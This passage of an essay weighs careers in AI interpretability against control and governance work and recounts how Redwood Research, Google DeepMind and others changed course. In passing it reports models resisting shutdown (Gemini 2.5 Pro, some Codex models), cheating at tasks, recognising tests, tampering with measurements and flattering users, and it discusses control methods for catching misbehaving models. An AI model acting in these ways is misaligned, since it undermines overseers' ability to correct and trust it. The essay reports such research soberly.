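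Two people could therefore agree that interpretability is half as valuable as other safety work and still disagree about whether its popularity with newcomers is good for safety. That popularity increases the total value of safety work if most of the newcomers would otherwise have gone into finance, but reduces it if most would have worked on control or governance.

We can add Segerie's honeypot to the model. Let m be the share of entrants who later move from interpretability to the alternative, and ignore the time they lose by starting in the wrong place. The average entrant is then worth

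(1 − m)v + ma

With the same values of v and a, this comes to 5 + 5m. If r is 0.9, AI safety gains only if more than 80% of the entrants move. If r is 0.3, it gains even if none of them do. The honeypot therefore works best on people who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, and is a poor approach for people who were already going to work on safety.

The model also separates recruitment from advice to individuals. For someone who has already decided to work on safety, r is 1, and the only question is where they would contribute more. An introductory course could reasonably use interpretability to attract people while its teachers advise many committed students to do something else.

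The model leaves out some possible effects. Attracting recruits who would otherwise have made AI systems more capable is worth more than the model implies if that work would have done harm. If interpretability itself leads many people into jobs making AI systems more capable, v should be lower. The values of v and a also change as each area grows, because early researchers can take the most promising projects and later ones may find fewer mentors.

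A newcomer's choice of field also matters less when places are limited. If a control team has four places and would have filled them anyway, an interpretability applicant who switches to control and gets a place displaces someone else. AI safety then gains only the difference between the two applicants, unless the displaced person finds something else useful to do. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that hiring and mentoring often limit an area's growth more than the number of interested people does. When places are scarce, adding a control mentor to a programme may change the mix of research more than persuading applicants to prefer control.

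### Finding out what recruits would otherwise do

The most direct way to estimate r is to ask people, before they start, what they would do if no interpretability position were available. This would be easy but not very reliable, because people often predict their own choices badly. They may also give the answer that the people running a safety programme would like to hear.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the later careers of MATS applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff for an offer. Suppose that two years later, 70% of the rejected applicants who hadn't found another way into interpretability were doing other safety work. That would suggest an r of about 0.7 for this group. The true figure might be higher, because rejection itself discourages some people from working on safety, as Segerie observed. A programme could reduce this problem by randomly assigning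 nearly equal applicants to streams in different areas, if they had agreed to accept either. This would also help to measure v and a, if people could agree on how to score the work.

The applicant pools for interpretability, evaluations and control at MATS in summer 2026 overlapped heavily, so many interpretability applicants were evidently willing to do other safety work. Segerie's students had already chosen to attend an AI safety bootcamp before he saw how much interpretability attracted them. On this limited evidence, r is probably closer to 0.9 than to 0.3 for people like these. It may be much lower for an academic who starts studying a model's internals out of curiosity and only later becomes interested in safety. A single value of r for the whole field would hide this difference, and programmes could reasonably treat the two groups differently.

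### What AI research agents change

By 2026, AI agents were already doing some of the work in this field, including auditing models for hidden behaviours and running interpretability experiments. This changes the value of human interpretability researchers relative to other safety researchers only if agents affect one area more than the other. If agents made people ten times as productive in both areas, v and a would both be ten times as large and the comparison would stay the same.

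The easiest tasks for agents to take over will probably be well-defined ones with quick, measurable results, which are also the tasks that attract beginners to interpretability. If agents did most of them, and a newcomer's contribution fell from 5 to 2 while the alternative stayed at 10, interpretability would fail the test even with r at 0.3. But a person who can direct many agents and recognise a false explanation might contribute 12 instead of 5, which would pass the test even with r at 0.9.

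Some evidence suggests that people still have a useful role. The agent in AuditBench often failed to follow up on clues from its tools. A person might have done better, but the experiment had no human auditors for comparison. Agents can also help with evaluations and control, so it isn't clear that automation will replace more human work in interpretability than in those areas. Work that depends on persuading governments or companies may be harder to automate.

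Newcomers need time to train, so they should consider what people will be able to contribute by the time their training ends. Someone who learns only to run standard experiments takes a bigger risk than someone who also learns to choose good questions and check results.

### Advice to newcomers

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people should try more than one area, because it is easy to learn only about interpretability, decide it is wonderful and never consider anything else. He recommends starting with small projects, and doesn't consider dropping one after two weeks a failure. He also thinks people judge their own suitability badly and apply to too few places. He would be sad if someone who could do solid interpretability work applied only to control and didn't get in.

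He also worried that few people seemed excited about making AI systems safe in the first place, for example by supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to check or by making models robust to deliberate attacks. Segerie, who favours governance, quotes career advice from Ngo that someone with no background in governance could plausibly write something within six months that advances knowledge of a governance topic. If Ngo is right, beginners can produce something useful fairly quickly in governance as well as in interpretability.

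*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* encourages newcomers to form their own views away from the influence of companies, then work backwards from a way their actions could help prevent a catastrophe. It suggests asking who will cite their work, because it is too easy to invent a story about its possible good uses. That question is a useful check on research that mostly helps to build products, but citations are a poor guide to a paper's effect on safety. A company might use a method to monitor its models without citing the paper, and a dangerous result might attract many citations from people trying to prevent its misuse.

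An undecided newcomer would probably learn more from doing a small project in interpretability and another in a more neglected area than from general arguments about the field. She could find out how much she enjoys each one, and an experienced researcher in each area could assess her work. She would also need to ask which area has someone available to supervise her, since a promising area may have no room for a beginner.

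## Research teams that left, changed or kept their interpretability work

Some teams spent years on interpretability and then had to decide whether to continue. Their decisions are evidence about the work's value, because a team knows about its own failed projects, many of which it never publishes. The evidence is weak, though, because only a handful of teams have publicly explained their decisions, and a team may change direction because of its funding, its staff or its employer's plans as well as its results. Teams also influence each other. When Google DeepMind announced its change of approach in late 2025, it thanked Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, among others, for making the same points earlier, so the two organisations' decisions shouldn't count as independent verdicts.

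### Redwood Research

Redwood had about six staff in mid-2021 and planned to double its technical staff every six months. A year later it had about 20 people, counting interns, and interpretability had become one of its main projects. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that Shlegeris urged the researchers to find a bigger circuit than anyone had found before, and that they found the one GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence. The researchers then tried to work out how well such circuits explained a model's behavior.

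Redwood Research's *Causal scrubbing* describes a test the team developed for explanations of how a model works. Suppose an explanation claims that part of a model responds only to whether a word has appeared before. Researchers can replace that part's activations with ones from a different text that matches on this point. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood applied the test to explanations researchers had proposed, and the scores were much worse than Shlegeris had expected. Even for induction heads in a two-layer model, the team had to refine its hypothesis four times to recover 86% of the loss.

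At Redwood, Greenblatt studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this question because the choice matters a lot to a model's overall performance, while he thought other researchers tended to pick behaviours that were easy to explain. He rewrote the models as a sum of terms, first for the effects of single words and then for pairs and larger combinations, and read a lot of web text to see what each term did. He found many small heuristics that corrected one another, and no way to reproduce their combined effect except by training another model. Redwood never published most of this work. Greenblatt cautions that the models were small, but he suspects that larger ones are mostly no easier to understand.

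In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's mechanistic interpretability bootcamp, Shlegeris asked himself whether the field made sense. He and his colleagues listed problems that people could solve only by working with a model's internals. For most of these problems, the best first project did not involve producing explanations that a person could understand.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie suspected that Redwood had stopped its interpretability work because whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. He was partly right. Greenblatt recalls that there was very often an easier route to any specific goal. But the poor scores had already discouraged the team, which also felt that it wasn't advancing the field and that published papers had made models sound better understood than they were. In the first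 half of 2023, Redwood was still looking for problems where using model internals might give an advantage, such as catching a model that tampers with the measurements people use to check on it. Simple methods did better than expected there too.

Redwood's later work on AI control began when Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, asked Shlegeris and Greenblatt what they would do if they had to align powerful AI systems immediately. Nearly every method they could describe clearly would either prevent a model from doing something harmful or catch it in the act. Their first control paper took about four months. By then Redwood was down to four full-time staff because some people who were keen on interpretability had left, partly by their own choice and partly by Shlegeris's.

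Shlegeris says Redwood should instead have done basically no interpretability and thought harder about how AI development would unfold. This is a judgement about Redwood's strengths as well as about the field. In the same conversation, he says he now thinks interpretability research is worthwhile, though for a different reason than he once did. Greenblatt would like to see more work on how models make decisions at a high level, and points out that people can study how crows make decisions without understanding crow neurons. Both men were speaking more than two years after the change, as leaders of an organisation known for control, so hindsight may have made the change look more reasoned than it was.

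Segerie also reported in 2023 that the AI company Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability, but this adds little on its own. Redwood's case is informative mainly because its leaders have described the experiments and arguments that changed their minds, so other people can judge whether those reasons apply to their own work.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping to find a readable description of any set of activations. The team compared designs by how accurately they rebuilt the activations from a given number of active features. But nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a slightly better SAE would let researchers do that they couldn't do before. The team later concluded that it had made serious tactical errors and would have learned faster by trying to do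 something useful with SAEs from the start.

When the team tested SAEs on recognising harmful requests, a linear probe did better. Smith and colleagues called this disheartening, but said it would not have changed the team's course without other groups' negative results on probing, steering and making models forget unwanted knowledge. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simple methods.

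In March 2025 the team therefore made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool and planned other work, such as comparing models before and after further training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length. It said it might return to this research if someone made real progress on SAEs' main flaws, and cited a new design, Matryoshka SAEs, as an encouraging sign.

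This decision lowered the priority of only one line of research within mechanistic interpretability, and Google DeepMind's new plans still involved looking inside models. Hendrycks and Hiscott overstated the change in May 2025 when they wrote that Google DeepMind was giving a lower priority to "its work on mechanistic interpretability". It also did not abandon SAEs. In December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of them.

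That same month the team announced a larger change. Over the previous year, it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering as its own goal. It asked whether this amounted to giving up, answered "Maybe?" and conceded that in a strictly technical sense it did.

### The pragmatic vision

The team gave two kinds of reasons for this change. First, models had begun to recognise tests and cheat at tasks, so researchers could now study most of the behaviour that worried them instead of imagining it. Second, the team was disappointed with ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Larger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error term, which suggested that the error was not just noise. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, so the experiment did not clearly show what the disabled part had done. Models also increasingly worked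 through long chains of reasoning and used outside tools, which made their behaviour harder to trace. Nobody had found a way to build inherently interpretable models cheaply enough for use at the largest scale.

The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help people prepare for very powerful AI. It then chooses a proxy task that researchers can attempt with existing models and that should measure progress toward the goal. For example, two researchers the team supervised through MATS wanted to control what a model learns when nobody can clean up its training data. As a proxy task, they built a dataset in which every example contained a misleading clue, then tried to stop the model from learning to use the clue, without changing the data. After several failed ideas, they succeeded by training the model with the directions that represented unwanted concepts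 removed from its activations.

The team tries the simplest method first, whatever the task. When studying shutdown resistance, the researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it plainly that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they never used any tool that reads activations. Palisade, a research group that also studies shutdown resistance, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Google's researchers couldn't examine the internals of those models, so they could only speculate that a model trained mainly to write code treats the shutdown script as another puzzle.

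The team also limits curiosity-driven work. It aims for about two weeks of free exploration, after which researchers should look for a task that would show their idea is right. They may extend the deadline once, but if they still can't find a task after a genuine effort, they should normally drop the project.

The team described ambitious work as "one bet among several" and did not call for ending it. It could not rule out that reverse-engineering would succeed with more time, but it thought an additional interpretability researcher would probably do more good with a pragmatic project. It wanted to judge ambitious methods by what they achieve on tasks rather than by how small their errors are.

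### Individual changes of mind

Nanda, who leads the team, had already revised his own estimate. In the July 2025 interview with Wiblin, he described moving from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Both views can imply a similar value for the research. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of a benefit worth 1,000 has an expected value of 20, and a 60% chance of a benefit worth 30 has an expected value of 18. The change matters much more to someone who thinks only an extraordinary breakthrough could make superintelligent systems safe, because they may see very little value in a medium-sized success.

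Other researchers have left for more personal reasons. Tan found after six months that fundamental methods didn't motivate him, and wrote that he felt very conflicted about leaving. At the time, the public was becoming more optimistic about interpretability, long-standing critics were withdrawing their doubts, and new kinds of SAE were appearing, so he was evidently not following a trend. His account is mostly about how well the work suited him, and a researcher with different tastes could accept all of it and stay.

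Accounts like Tan's are rare. One long-standing critic thanked Nanda for writing about the team's change, saying "Most people pivot quietly." If he is right, the published accounts understate how many people have left. The same critic said the field stayed popular for years because people deferred too much to Olah. Imitation could therefore explain why some researchers stayed as well as why some left.

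### Teams that kept ambitious programmes

Anthropic is the most prominent developer that has kept investing in the field. In his 2025 essay, Amodei called working out what models are thinking a task of "overriding importance". The company's researchers published the global workspace paper in July 2026, and Anthropic still analyzes its models' internals in its release audits. Much of this work is fairly pragmatic, however. For example, a team of five under Jack Lindsey steered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

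Greenblatt thinks the field's aims have shifted without anyone quite admitting it. He recalls an early summary of Olah's views that described turning entire models into understandable code, and asks whether people have dropped that goal. He also fears that Anthropic may be planning to rely on interpretability in ways that nobody there has thought through. Shlegeris says some Anthropic employees share his and Greenblatt's frustration with the company's interpretability work but don't talk about it. These are second-hand claims from two critics. If they are even partly true, Anthropic's safety researchers agree with its continued investment in interpretability less than that investment suggests.

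At OpenAI, Gao published his case for near-complete understanding on 5 December 2025, four days after Google DeepMind's post. He and his colleagues were training models with few connections, a kind of inherently interpretable model. The Google team did not expect such models to become affordable at the largest scale, so the two teams disagreed about a technical forecast as well as strategy. But the evidence OpenAI published about GPT-6 Astra's alignment did not come from Gao's programme.

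Goodfire drew the opposite conclusion from the same slow progress. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked full time on interpretability, and argued that it would be remarkable to give up when so few had seriously tried. He wanted "radically more investment, energy, and talent" for the field. Ho also disagreed with Potts about GPT-4o's flattery, which Potts saw as a problem that people had handled without interpretability. OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, and Ho thinks good tools for examining its internals might have let them trace that impression to a specific cause, though nobody has shown that they would have.

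Goodfire was already developing ways to break a model's weights into simple pieces by then, and Bushnaq and colleagues applied this approach to a small language model in 2026. That is a real advance for ambitious interpretability, although commercial models are vastly larger. Goodfire's persistence is weaker evidence of the field's value than its results are, since a company founded to do interpretability can hardly decide to abandon the field.

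### Objections to the pragmatic turn

The 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that called pragmatic interpretability a trap argues that the approach judges projects both by how much they help people understand a model and by how much they improve some measure of safety. Because only the second is easy to measure, it comes to decide which projects survive. Researchers who study internals must then do that extra work while competing with people who just write better prompts, and the winning method may have taught nobody anything about the model. The essay recommends committing to one aim or the other.

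Google DeepMind had already answered part of this by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. In one of its examples, two MATS researchers compared a model trained to reason with the ordinary model it was made from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the ordinary model could already backtrack like this but mainly failed to do it at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports their explanation whether or not the method outperforms others.

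The essay's main example also counts against its conclusion. According to the essay, natural-language autoencoders' descriptions of a model's activations may include thoughts the model never had. Testing the descriptions on a task can expose this kind of fault. When Karvonen and colleagues asked AI agents to predict what would change a model's behaviour, these descriptions did not improve the predictions.

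A harder case is a correct insight that nobody yet knows how to test. Under the team's rules, researchers would probably drop it after a few weeks. Richard Ngo pressed this point in the comments on Google DeepMind's post, repeating his argument against Segerie that it is nearly impossible to identify in advance a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs. He worried that constant talk of impact and comparative advantage steers people away from open-ended curiosity. He also thought that people could know beforehand that an approach based on scientific principles would work, whereas with engineering fixes they might have to get lucky.

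The team replied to this objection, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work there should be, but they agreed that some of the field should do it. They expected too many people to do it anyway, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They thought the hard part was telling which ideas are the great ones, and that a two-week limit at least forces people to ask. Shah, arguing with Ngo in the comments, said that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. He thought that monitoring models' reasoning or controlling their actions could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance.

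Lindsey's experience partly supports Ngo's side. Google DeepMind's first example in its case for pragmatism is his team's steering of Sonnet 4.5, but that work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, which gave them something to test. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Google DeepMind replies that his team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to discover, and that most researchers have neither.

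Another objection is that the choice of tasks may favour prefilling the start of a model's answer over tools that read activations, because prefilling works well on current models. One commenter expected prefilling to fail as models learn to detect it. Researchers could test this by teaching a model about prefilling and then comparing the methods again. The team prefers to study behaviour that arises in real models, because artificial ones have quirks that may not carry over, but it accepted that a specially trained model can be a good way to test a specific prediction.

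The team's advice to other researchers also depends on how many of them are already pursuing complete reverse-engineering, which it said was "pretty hard to tell". Its impression was that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven science, but that category is much broader than complete reverse-engineering. If few of them are really trying to reverse-engineer whole models, moving one more researcher to a pragmatic project could leave very few people working on that ambitious goal.
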